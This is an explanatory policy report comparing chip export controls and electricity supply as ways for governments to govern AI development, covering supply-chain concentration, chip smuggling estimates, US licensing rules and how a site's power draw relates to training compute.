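# Energy and chips compared as points of control over AI

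## What makes an input to AI a point of control

Large AI systems depend on two physical inputs, specialised computer chips and electricity, and a government can try to influence who builds these systems by controlling access to either. The established approach is to restrict chips, mainly through export controls, which require a government licence for sales to certain countries or users. Governments could also restrict electricity through the permits, grid connections and fuel that a large site needs. This newer idea is disputed because electricity comes from many sources and an operator without a grid connection may be able to generate its own.

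### Chips, power and the scale of demand

An AI data center is an industrial building, or a campus of several, that holds thousands of AI chips, which are processors built for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. A model learns patterns from very large amounts of data during training, and the finished model answers requests during inference. Both consist of simple calculations called floating-point operations (FLOP), and "compute" means how much of this calculation is available or used. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts a recent frontier training run at around 10^26 FLOP, and developers use hundreds of thousands of chips at once to finish one in a reasonable time.

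Closely packed chips give off intense heat. Less than half of a site's power goes to the chips, and much of the rest goes to cooling. The power supply also has to be steady. *The Rise of "Watt's Law"*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares training to an always-on industrial process in which thousands of chips work in step, often for weeks. An interruption to some of them can hold up the rest.

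Power is the rate of energy use, measured in watts. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts, about the output of one large power station. The average American household uses about 29,000 watt-hours a day, an average of 1.2 kilowatts, so one megawatt would supply roughly 830 homes. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each eight-chip system draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster needs a little over 25 MW before networking, storage and cooling. Sites have grown much larger since. The first phase of a Meta data center due by early 2028 will have a capacity of 1.7 GW, about the peak demand of Seattle.

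AI chips worldwide would have needed about 30 GW at the end of 2025 if all of them had run at full load together, according to an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. That is close to the peak demand of New York State (31 GW) and well above that of the Netherlands (19 GW). Epoch multiplied the number of chips sold by each chip's maximum rated draw, then by 2.5 to cover servers, cooling and the rest of the facility. Epoch's *AI Chip Sales* puts a site's draw at roughly twice the rating of its chips, which would lower the total to about 24 GW.

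A more recent estimate is higher. According to Yicai's *机构：预估2026年全球数据中心电力需求容量将达161GW，年增约31%* (2026), the market research firm TrendForce expects data centers of all kinds to need 161 GW in 2026, with AI servers making up 33.4% of that, or about 54 GW. TrendForce and Epoch use different methods, so the gap between 30 and 54 GW doesn't measure one year's growth. Power demand is still growing fast, though. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the computing capacity of the world's AI chips has increased about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Better energy efficiency offsets only part of this increase.

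### Why a bottleneck is not always a lever

Many observers now describe power as the bottleneck in the AI buildout. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* called it the tightest constraint on American computing in 2025. Data centers in Northern Virginia, the world's largest market for them, faced waits of up to seven years for electricity, and the largest cloud companies could not power all the chips they already had. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) also identifies power grids, not chips, as the real bottleneck. Worldwide, more than 2,500 GW of projects, including power plants and batteries as well as data centers, are stuck in grid connection queues, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*.

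A bottleneck is the input in shortest supply at a given time, whether or not anyone can withhold it. A chokepoint is an input that a few actors can withhold and that the user cannot soon replace. For example, when a home printer's paper tray is empty, paper is the bottleneck, but nobody can stop the owner from printing by refusing to sell her paper, because every supermarket stocks it. If the printer accepts only its maker's ink cartridges, the cartridge is a chokepoint, even when it is full and the paper tray is empty.

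Even if power is the bottleneck for AI, it is a good point of control only if someone can refuse it to a chosen operator and that operator cannot get it elsewhere before the refusal takes effect. A long queue for power establishes neither condition. It delays every applicant, including those a regulator has no wish to delay, and lasts only as long as the shortage. The shortage may also be less severe than it looks. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centers but has difficulty delivering it. Ostrovsky reports an estimate that the American grid could recover 76 GW of spare capacity if data centers cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, through partial shutdowns at peak times. The engineering is hard, but the estimate suggests that changing how data centers operate could ease much of the constraint.

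Scarcity gives a regulator some leverage. If turbines and transformers are also on back order, an operator without a grid connection will take longer to find another source of power. Scarcity also makes a place in the grid queue valuable enough that a developer may accept conditions to get one.

Raising the price is a poor means of control in either case. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of concentration in AI's supply chain, points out that when an input makes up a small share of the final product's cost, a higher price for it barely changes that cost. The threat from a chokepoint is losing the input. Electricity costs little compared with the chips it runs, so a surcharge on power would probably deter few AI developers. For the same reason, a developer refused a grid connection can afford to pay heavily for a substitute.

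### From four properties to five tests

Sastry and colleagues compared compute with the other inputs to AI to see which a government could most feasibly govern. They rated each input on four properties: detectability, excludability, quantifiability and the concentration of its supply chain. Compute scored high on all four, and no other input scored high on any. Data did worst on detectability and concentration, algorithms on detectability and excludability, and researchers' talent on quantifiability.

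Detectability is how easily an outsider can find the activity. A large cluster fills a building the size of several football fields, draws tens of megawatts, and goes through a complex permitting and power allocation process. Much of compute's detectability therefore comes from its energy supply, even though the paper's argument is about chips. The International Energy Agency (IEA) already tracks dedicated AI sites by satellite, and the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that their capacity more than tripled in 18 months. However, an operator could hide a site underground or inside another industrial facility, and an observer who finds the building still does not know which models run there.

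An input is excludable if someone can deny particular users access to it. Whoever possesses a chip decides who may use it, and two users cannot use the same computing capacity at once. But anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost once they are published. For example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

Quantifiability is simpler. An inspector can count the chips in a cluster and estimate what it could do from each chip model's measurable specifications for speed, memory and communication. No similar measure exists for a research team's talent.

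Supply chain concentration is how few firms make the product. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It relies on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds, to print the finest circuit patterns. Akimitsu measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of suppliers' squared percentage market shares. A market with one supplier scores 100² = 10,000, and one with four equal suppliers scores 4 × 25² = 2,500. US antitrust agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Leading-edge lithography scores 10,000, advanced chip packaging 8,100, and high-bandwidth memory 4,174. Cloud computing, which is much closer to the final customer, scores 1,410.

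These ratings concern what is possible in principle. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cautions that policies built on them often assume technical feasibility without demonstrating it. The four properties also fit chips better than electricity. A local utility is often the only grid supplier in its area, so it would rate as high as ASML on concentration, but it is a much weaker chokepoint if the customer can install generators within a year or build in the next state. A fair comparison therefore has to add substitution time and legal reach. Merging detectability and quantifiability then leaves five tests.

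- How few suppliers are there? A refusal works only if every supplier joins in it, and agreement is easier to secure from one company than from fifty.
- How long does a substitute take? A control binds until the user has found or built a replacement, which may take weeks for one input and decades for another.
- Whom does it reach? A government can bind only those within its legal power, and too narrow a reach invites displacement, the move of a restricted activity to a place where the restriction does not apply.
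- Can it be aimed at one user? A measure that stops a single data center is far more usable than one that also cuts off the hospital on the same power line.
- Can use be seen and measured? Without this a regulator cannot tell who is complying, or set a threshold that exempts small users.

### Chips alone, or chips and energy

The case for relying on chips starts from the abundance of power. Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman, Josh You and Jean-Stanislas Denain argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than people think, in a newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. One reason, according to Ostrovsky, is that operators who can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power too. Gas, sunlight, wind and uranium can all supply it, and almost every country can generate some. Leading-edge chips have no comparable alternative. On this view, a data center that leaves the grid has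 only changed its source of a commodity, but it could not run AI without chips.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. States could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. Access to chips would therefore be the incentive to join. Electricity could hardly serve as that incentive, since a state outside the agreement could build its own power stations.

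Supporters of a second control can accept all of this about the supply of chips and still object that export controls act at the moment of sale. Epoch AI notes that AI hardware generally lasts several years, so stockpiled or smuggled chips keep working long after the licensing authority has lost track of them. Power, by contrast, must be supplied continuously. A site of several hundred megawatts is also hard to move, and it needs land, substations or turbines, and fuel, over which public authorities often already have some say. Someone who evades a chip control still has to obtain these. This is the argument for layering, which means applying two or more controls so that whoever gets past one still meets another.

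The argument for energy takes most of its premises from work with other aims. CSIS provides evidence that electricity constrains American developers, but it wants the government to speed up supply, and it notes that off-grid gas plants avoid connection delays. Sastry and colleagues provide evidence that power and permits make sites visible, but their paper recommends governing compute. The energy position therefore has less support than the chip position, though it may still be right.

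An energy control on very large sites would also not reach much of the world's compute. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, citing Epoch AI, reports that just over 60 of the largest sites, some still under construction, have a capacity equal to about 27% of the AI compute deployed worldwide. If frontier training stays at such sites, that share may matter most. If it spreads across many smaller sites, an energy control would miss it, while a chip control might not. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that limits on total compute may not keep frontier capability scarce, because returns to scale diminish and developers with less compute catch up. This objection applies equally to energy and chip controls, since both work by restricting compute.

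### What a regulator loses when a site leaves the grid

A grid connection consists of a physical link to the public network and the utility's agreement to let a site draw power from it. To get one, a developer has to tell the utility where the site will be, how many megawatts it will draw and when, often years before the first chip arrives. Once the site is running, the utility's meter records its consumption independently of the operator. The connection also allows curtailment, an ordered or agreed cut in the electricity a customer draws, and in an emergency the utility can disconnect the site.

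When a data center draws its power directly from generators built beside it, the operator controls the meter and the switch. The utility also loses its advance notice, unless the site keeps a grid connection as backup. To recover any of these, a regulator would need a separate legal duty for operators to report consumption or shut down on request.

The International Energy Agency estimates that 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas generation could be supplying data centers by 2030, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. The lower figure is half of Epoch's total for all AI chips at the end of 2025. But a site with its own turbines still has to obtain chips, and it still occupies land, burns fuel and emits exhaust in some government's territory.

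## How well chip controls hold

The need for a second point of control depends partly on how well chip controls work. Chips are well suited to control because their supply chain is concentrated, but the controls have worked less well in practice. Smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands of AI chips into China, and Chinese companies have legally rented others in Southeast Asia.

### Five steps to a finished chip

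Design is the first step in making an AI chip, and the easiest to enter. A well-funded team can take a new chip to production in roughly two to four years, although building software that developers want to use takes longer. Nvidia is the largest designer, and AMD, Google, Amazon and China's Huawei also design AI chips.

A factory then prints the design onto silicon with light. The finest patterns need ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Research on EUV began in the 1980s, but chipmakers did not use it for mass production until 2019. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype that generates EUV light. The prototype had not yet produced a working chip, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for one. A factory without EUV can expose each layer several times on older machines. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer,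 does this, but the process is slower and leaves more of the chips defective.

Only Samsung and Intel come close to TSMC in advanced fabrication. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, using a process it already ran in Taiwan. A company without that experience would need much longer. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, says that new semiconductor manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature.

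High-bandwidth memory sits in stacks beside the processor and supplies data fast enough to keep it running. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. Akimitsu's concentration score for this market is 4,174, equivalent to about 2.4 equal-sized suppliers (10,000 ÷ 4,174). CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, is trying to enter the market and is probably several years behind. ABC News reports that even approved buyers struggle to get enough (*What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026).

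Packaging joins the processor and its memory into one unit. TSMC dominates this step, which has a market concentration score of 8,100, equivalent to one firm holding 90% of the market (90² = 8,100). Packaging is probably the quickest manufacturing step to replace, since other packaging companies could expand within a few years.

These replacement times are rough estimates. But a control has to hold at only one step, because a processor is useless without memory or packaging. A bigger difficulty for the United States is that ASML and TSMC, the companies at the hardest steps, are foreign. The United States therefore needs either the cooperation of other governments or laws that reach beyond its borders.

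### How a licence reaches buyers abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the licensing system. An exporter has to state who will receive the chips and for what purpose, and BIS can refuse the sale or approve it with conditions.

US rules still apply to an American chip after it leaves the country. If a Malaysian company buys Nvidia servers and resells them to China, the resale is a "reexport" and needs a licence just as a direct sale would. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with American technology. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, but its factories depend on American equipment and software, so the chips fall under US rules. The latest regulations keep the rule's worldwide scope for advanced chips, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law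 firm Morrison Foerster.

American courts cannot easily punish a company in Kuala Lumpur or Shenzhen, so the main threat is that BIS will cut it off from future American technology. Losing that access would seriously hurt a cloud company that wants next year's chips, but it hardly matters to a shell company set up to make one shipment.

### Rules and sales in December 2026

American policy has changed direction several times. BIS began requiring licences for advanced AI chips sold to China in October 2022 and tightened the limits a year later. Nvidia responded with the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply. The Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The Chinese government then restricted H20 imports. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much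 faster H200 to approved Chinese customers if 25% of the proceeds went to the United States. A rule in January 2026 then let BIS consider such sales case by case.

BIS moved the other way on 19 November 2026, when a new rule took effect. Its official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), sets out two main restrictions. (American regulators now write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence", following an executive order.)

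One restriction covers rented computing. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data center, in any country, that supplies significant computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a score of about 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s. A cluster that size draws only about 1 MW before cooling. Networked data centers count together, so operators cannot stay under the threshold by splitting customers between them. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies run.

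The other restriction requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. The same rule makes it harder for Chinese designers to order advanced chips from foreign factories. In 2024, TSMC stopped supplying one such designer, Sophgo, after a chip it had made for Sophgo turned up in a Huawei AI processor.

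Licensed sales to China have stopped for now. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H200, in its third quarter but is no longer shipping them. A week earlier, Erich Grunewald, a researcher who studies chip smuggling, had estimated that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new policy. If both figures are right, each chip brought in about $60,000. That seems high, so the real number of chips may be larger.

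Nvidia has also tightened its own terms. It now sets its cloud partners a quota of 51% for non-Chinese customers, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). On 30 November, Nvidia announced that cloud companies would have to verify the identity and location of the people using its advanced chips, according to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026). These are company commitments made under heavy political pressure, and Nvidia could relax them when the pressure eases.

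Policy reversals weaken chip controls even when each rule is sound. Buyers who expect a ban next year have a reason to stockpile now, and Chinese chipmakers can tell investors that no Chinese customer should depend on an American supplier.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

The most detailed public estimate of chip smuggling is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Its central estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This unit counts chips by computing power, so one newer B200 counts as more than two H100s. The central estimate would be about a third of the AI compute in China and 3% of the world's.

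Epoch's researchers estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. They first added up the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this total for allegations that may be false and shipments that may never have reached China. Then they scaled it up for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators detect about a quarter of it, and got 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the volume each one handles, and gave 700,000.

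The two results are close, which is somewhat reassuring, but both depend heavily on guesses. Epoch's researchers considered detection rates from 10% to 80% plausible. At 10%, each known smuggled chip implies ten in total, and at 80%, only 1.25. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. Epoch estimates 169,000 for that year and 280,000 for 2025.

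Trade statistics offer a separate check. Juniewicz shows in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the industry research firm SemiAnalysis, found similar gaps worth at least $11 billion in 2026. Trade records never match perfectly, and the category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. But the servers coming through Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, a price only AI servers reach.

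SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Epoch's median estimate is about 466,000 physical chips, which would draw between 0.6 and 0.9 GW at 1.3 to 2 kilowatts each, including their servers. The two estimates are compatible because SemiAnalysis's figure presumably includes most of 2026.

A few large cases account for most of the known volume of smuggled chips. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro, an American server maker, with smuggling AI servers to China. The indictment describes $2.5 billion of servers that went to a front company and traces $510 million of them to China. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) points out that the reported buyer, a firm in Bangkok, would have needed more than 100 MW of data center capacity to run the servers. All of Thailand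 has only a few hundred megawatts, so asking about electricity might have exposed the order.

The evidence on Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is less clear. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, and Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of them when it audited the company. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Even with full sales records and permission to inspect, Nvidia needed repeated visits to find one customer's chips.

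Searches of public documents find far less. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched six months of Chinese procurement records and found 56 restricted chips. It also searched trade data from 2023 to 2025 and found 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million in total, roughly half a percent of the value in the Supermicro case.

Smuggled chips can resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch, and Downing reports a black-market price of $2.8 million for a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips. Buyers also lose the manufacturer's support and cannot openly plan a very large site. The controls have therefore made advanced chips scarcer and more expensive in China, but have not kept the chips out.

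### Rented computing and Chinese chips

Until November, a Chinese company could avoid the risk of smuggling chips by renting servers abroad. Megaspeed installed Nvidia servers in Southeast Asian data centers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. This was generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its parent company had its headquarters in China. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that BIS was already studying such arrangements in the summer, after Kimi K3, a Chinese model, drew attention to them.

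Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. Epoch's estimate is a third, but it leaves out chips that stay abroad. If both are about right, Chinese firms rent nearly as much restricted computing power as smugglers have brought in, although the two estimates are for different dates.

The new rule seems to have had quick effects. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data center operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. But the rule still allows a Chinese company to build a data center in the United States and use it from abroad. It is too early to know whether landlords will identify their tenants honestly. The rule depends on what an exporter knows, and a tenant can hide its parent company behind several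 other companies.

China's own chips are a slower way around the controls. Epoch equates the 300,000 H100-equivalents in known allegations to a quarter of what China had imported legally or made itself by the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 1.2 million. Imported H20s account for about 220,000 of these, leaving roughly a million at most for Chinese production and all other legal imports. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year.

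Chinese manufacturers held 41% of the country's market for AI servers in 2025, according to Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*. Nvidia's share fell from about 95% in 2022 to 55%. Critics of export controls cite such numbers to argue that the policy is building up an industry that will eventually make it ineffective. They may be right, but market share overstates the industry's progress so far, because cutting Nvidia's sales raises every other company's percentage even if none of them makes more chips. China's government was also pursuing self-sufficiency in semiconductors well before 2022, so some of the growth would have happened without the controls. Limits on lithography machines and memory slow that growth.

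### Chips that are already installed

Chips already running in Chinese, Malaysian or Emirati data centers would keep running even if BIS refused every licence application. The November rule is meant to control some of them. A foreign data center that bought its chips for permitted customers now needs a licence for the change of use if it later starts renting significant computing power to Chinese customers. A data center that was already doing so has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. One that continues without a licence will "face future export restrictions". Because that penalty affects only future purchases, an operator that already has all the chips it wants can ignore it.

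Barnett considers an international agreement that would prohibit training runs above a compute threshold and move all large clusters into monitored data centers. Governments could enforce it only if they could find the chips. Few factories make these chips, so Barnett judges that new production is considerably easier to track than chips that have already changed hands. Smuggled chips are especially hard to trace because they leave no formal records. States that expect an agreement may stockpile chips beforehand, and may refuse to let inspectors into military data centers. Each government would also have to convince its rivals that it has no hidden chips, which is difficult even if it has none.

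Most AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centers, which makes chip controls easier to enforce. However, even a small untracked share can amount to many chips. Barnett suggests that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Epoch's median estimate for smuggled chips is only 3% of the world's compute, but that is more than six times Barnett's upper figure. These chips are scattered among many owners, so nobody could use them all for one training run today. Better methods of training across distant sites would make it easier to combine them.

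How much the installed chips matter depends on how fast the world's AI computing capacity grows and how fast algorithms improve. If capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, a buyer who received no new chips would have 30% of its original share of the world total after one year and 9% after two. Stopping deliveries therefore puts a competitor behind quickly. But Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, so the same chips can train more capable models every year, even as their owner falls behind the leaders. An export control may be enough for a government that wants to stay ahead of a rival, but preventing anyone from reaching a dangerous level of capability also requires dealing with the installed chips.

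If states cannot trust the monitoring of chips, Barnett's last resort is to power the chips off or disconnect them and let foreign inspectors confirm this. That would sacrifice all the useful work the chips could do.

### China and the Gulf

China and the Gulf states have plenty of energy but depend on others for the best chips, so their cases help distinguish the effect of chips from that of energy.

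Abundant power has not made up for China's shortage of chips. China added more than 400 GW of generating capacity in 2024, according to its National Energy Administration. Epoch's estimates imply that the country had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At 1.3 kilowatts each, these would draw 2.6 GW. Doubling that to allow for cooling and less efficient Chinese chips gives about 5 GW, or little more than 1% of one year's new capacity. Most of the new capacity is solar and wind, which on average produce well below their maximum, but it could still supply China's AI chips more than ten times over. Yet Chinese companies pay black-market prices for Nvidia servers and rent others abroad.

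Cheap power can partly offset weaker chips. In 2025, SemiAnalysis compared Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend chips, with Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system. Huawei's system delivered about 1.7 times the computing power and drew about four times the electricity, so it used roughly 2.3 times as much energy per operation. A country with spare power can tolerate that. But Huawei also needed more than five times as many chips, so the offset works only as far as Chinese factories can supply the processors and memory. If their output grows enough, China's surplus of power will become a real advantage, and American chip controls will matter less.

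The Chinese case provides little evidence about whether an energy control could work, because no foreign government can deny China electricity and so nobody has tried. It also doesn't prove that American controls caused all of China's chip shortage, because the Chinese government itself restricted H20 imports and strong demand has made advanced chips scarce everywhere.

The Gulf states have plentiful gas, sunlight and capital, but no chip industry. In May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi. That November, the Commerce Department allowed G42, the Emirati company building it, and Humain, a Saudi company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, G42's allowance would draw around 70 MW, less than 2% of the planned campus's capacity. The pace of US approvals limited what G42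 could build much more than its energy supply did. The November 2026 rule restores licence requirements for a group of countries that includes Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, so the two countries still depend on US approval for chips.

The Gulf case shows that the United States can withhold an input that a rich, energy-exporting state cannot replace. So far, though, American officials have mostly used this leverage to win investment and security assurances, so the case doesn't show that they will use it to restrain AI. The leverage would shrink if Huawei had enough chips to export. Energy still matters, because cheap electricity is one reason developers want to build in the Gulf. If the United States restricted power for data centers at home, more developers would probably look to the Gulf, and chip licences would be Washington's main way of stopping them.

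### Chips on the five tests

Chips score very differently on the five tests before and after delivery. An energy control is unlikely to work as well as a chip licence at the point of sale. It would be more useful if it could restrict chips already running, where licences are weakest.

| Test | Chips not yet delivered | Chips already installed |
|---|---|---|
| How few suppliers? | Strong. One company makes EUV machines, one dominates fabrication and three make nearly all the memory. | Weak. Many owners, landlords and dealers hold them. |
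| How long does a substitute take? | Strong. Replacement takes years at most steps and possibly decades for EUV, though weaker Chinese chips fill part of the gap. | Weak. The owner needs no substitute until the chips wear out or become obsolete. |
| Whom does it reach? | Fairly strong. US rules follow the chip abroad, but work best on companies that want more American chips. | Weak. The main penalty is the loss of future supplies. |
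| Can it be aimed at one user? | Strong on paper, because a licence names the buyer. Front companies and hidden tenants blur the aim. | Moderate. A landlord can cut off a tenant, but BIS has no switch of its own. |
| Can use be seen and measured? | Moderate. Factories can count every chip, but Epoch's central assumption is that three-quarters of diversion goes undetected. | Moderate at large known sites, weak for smuggled chips. |

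## What a site's power use reveals about its computing

A regulator can use the number of megawatts a data center can draw to estimate roughly how many AI chips it could run, and from that the most computing it could do in a given time. Power records therefore help regulators find large sites and check what their operators declare. They are much less useful for finding a particular training run, because many capable models can now be trained with only a small fraction of a large site's capacity.

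### From megawatts to operations

The conversion takes two steps.

Chips = site power ÷ power per chip, including cooling and overhead

Compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can perform each second under ideal conditions. Utilisation is the share of that speed it reaches in practice, which is below 100% because chips spend much of a training run waiting for data. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second and would perform 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed.

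Nvidia's newer GB200 system packs 72 chips into one rack. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* lists the rack's peak speed as 360 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, or 5 quadrillion per chip. The rack itself draws 132 kilowatts. Epoch adds 10% for networking and other equipment, then multiplies by 1.35 for cooling and electrical losses, which gives 196 kilowatts per rack and 2.7 kilowatts per chip. One megawatt therefore supports about 370 chips.

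A training run of 10^26 operations that lasts 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% utilisation needs about 5,800 chips, because each chip contributes 5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6, or about 1.7 × 10^22, operations. The chips fill 80 racks and draw 16 MW. If the developer uses 16-bit numbers, which are more precise, each chip works half as fast, so the run needs twice as many.

| Training run | Chips | Site power |
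|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations, GB200, 8-bit, 100 days, 40% utilisation | 5,800 | 16 MW |
| The same with 16-bit numbers | 11,600 | 32 MW |
| The same as the first row, over 200 days | 2,900 | 8 MW |
| The same as the first row, at 30% utilisation | 7,700 | 21 MW |
| The same as the first row, on older H100 chips | 14,500 | 27 MW |
| 10^25 operations, otherwise as the first row | 580 | 1.6 MW |

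Utilisation alone greatly changes how much power a training run needs. Epoch has seen values from 17% to 55% in notable training runs, and the run in the first row would need about 37 MW at the lowest value and 11 MW at the highest. So a regulator who knows only a site's megawatts can estimate the most computing it could have done, but not precisely how much it did.

The formula fits the best-documented large run. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from a research institute for the electricity industry, estimates that xAI trained Grok 3 with about 4 × 10^26 operations on at least 100,000 H100 chips, at a site with a peak capacity of around 150 MW. At 16-bit speed and 40% utilisation, 100,000 chips would need about 116 days to do that many operations, which is plausible because EPRI reports that the longest frontier runs now exceed 100 days.

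Training more slowly lowers a run's power draw but not its total energy use. The 16 MW run uses about 38 gigawatt-hours, whether it takes 100 days at 16 MW or 200 days at 8 MW. A rule based on annual consumption would therefore be harder to avoid by training slowly than a rule based on megawatts. It would still fail if the site also did other work, because the meter records only the site's total.

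### Capable models from small sites

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need oversight. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and California's SB 53, a law on frontier developers, sets its threshold at 10^26. If training runs of that size always needed a conspicuous site, laws could use a power threshold instead of a compute threshold.

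Anthropic's recent disclosures show that a site's power use doesn't reveal how capable its models are. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later stages of training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that set performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Training any of these models on GB200 chips over 100 days would have required at most 16 MW at 8-bit precision, or 32 MW at 16-bit. A 20 MW line, such as the one in a bill by US Senator Bernie Sanders, falls between the two.

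The word "most" allows for exceptions. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) started a discussion of the figure on the forum LessWrong, where commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. But the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, so it does not omit a large part of the work.

IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs to miss some capable models and thinks regulation should also consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25. A training run of that size needs eight GB200 racks and 1.6 MW, about the average demand of 1,300 American homes. Any electricity rule that covered such a site would also cover a great many ordinary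 buildings.

### What a gigawatt measures

A gigawatt of GB200 systems could carry out more than 60 of these 10^26 runs at once. But developers use most of their capacity for experiments and serving customers, so a rule for very large sites would mainly affect those activities.

OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have disclosed its total power capacity over several years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts it at 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Research and development took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, and inference took the rest. In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments rather than to the final training runs of released models. Anthropic's spending was split similarly in 2025, with about $4.1 billion going to computing for research and development and $2.7 billion to inference, according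 to Epoch AI.

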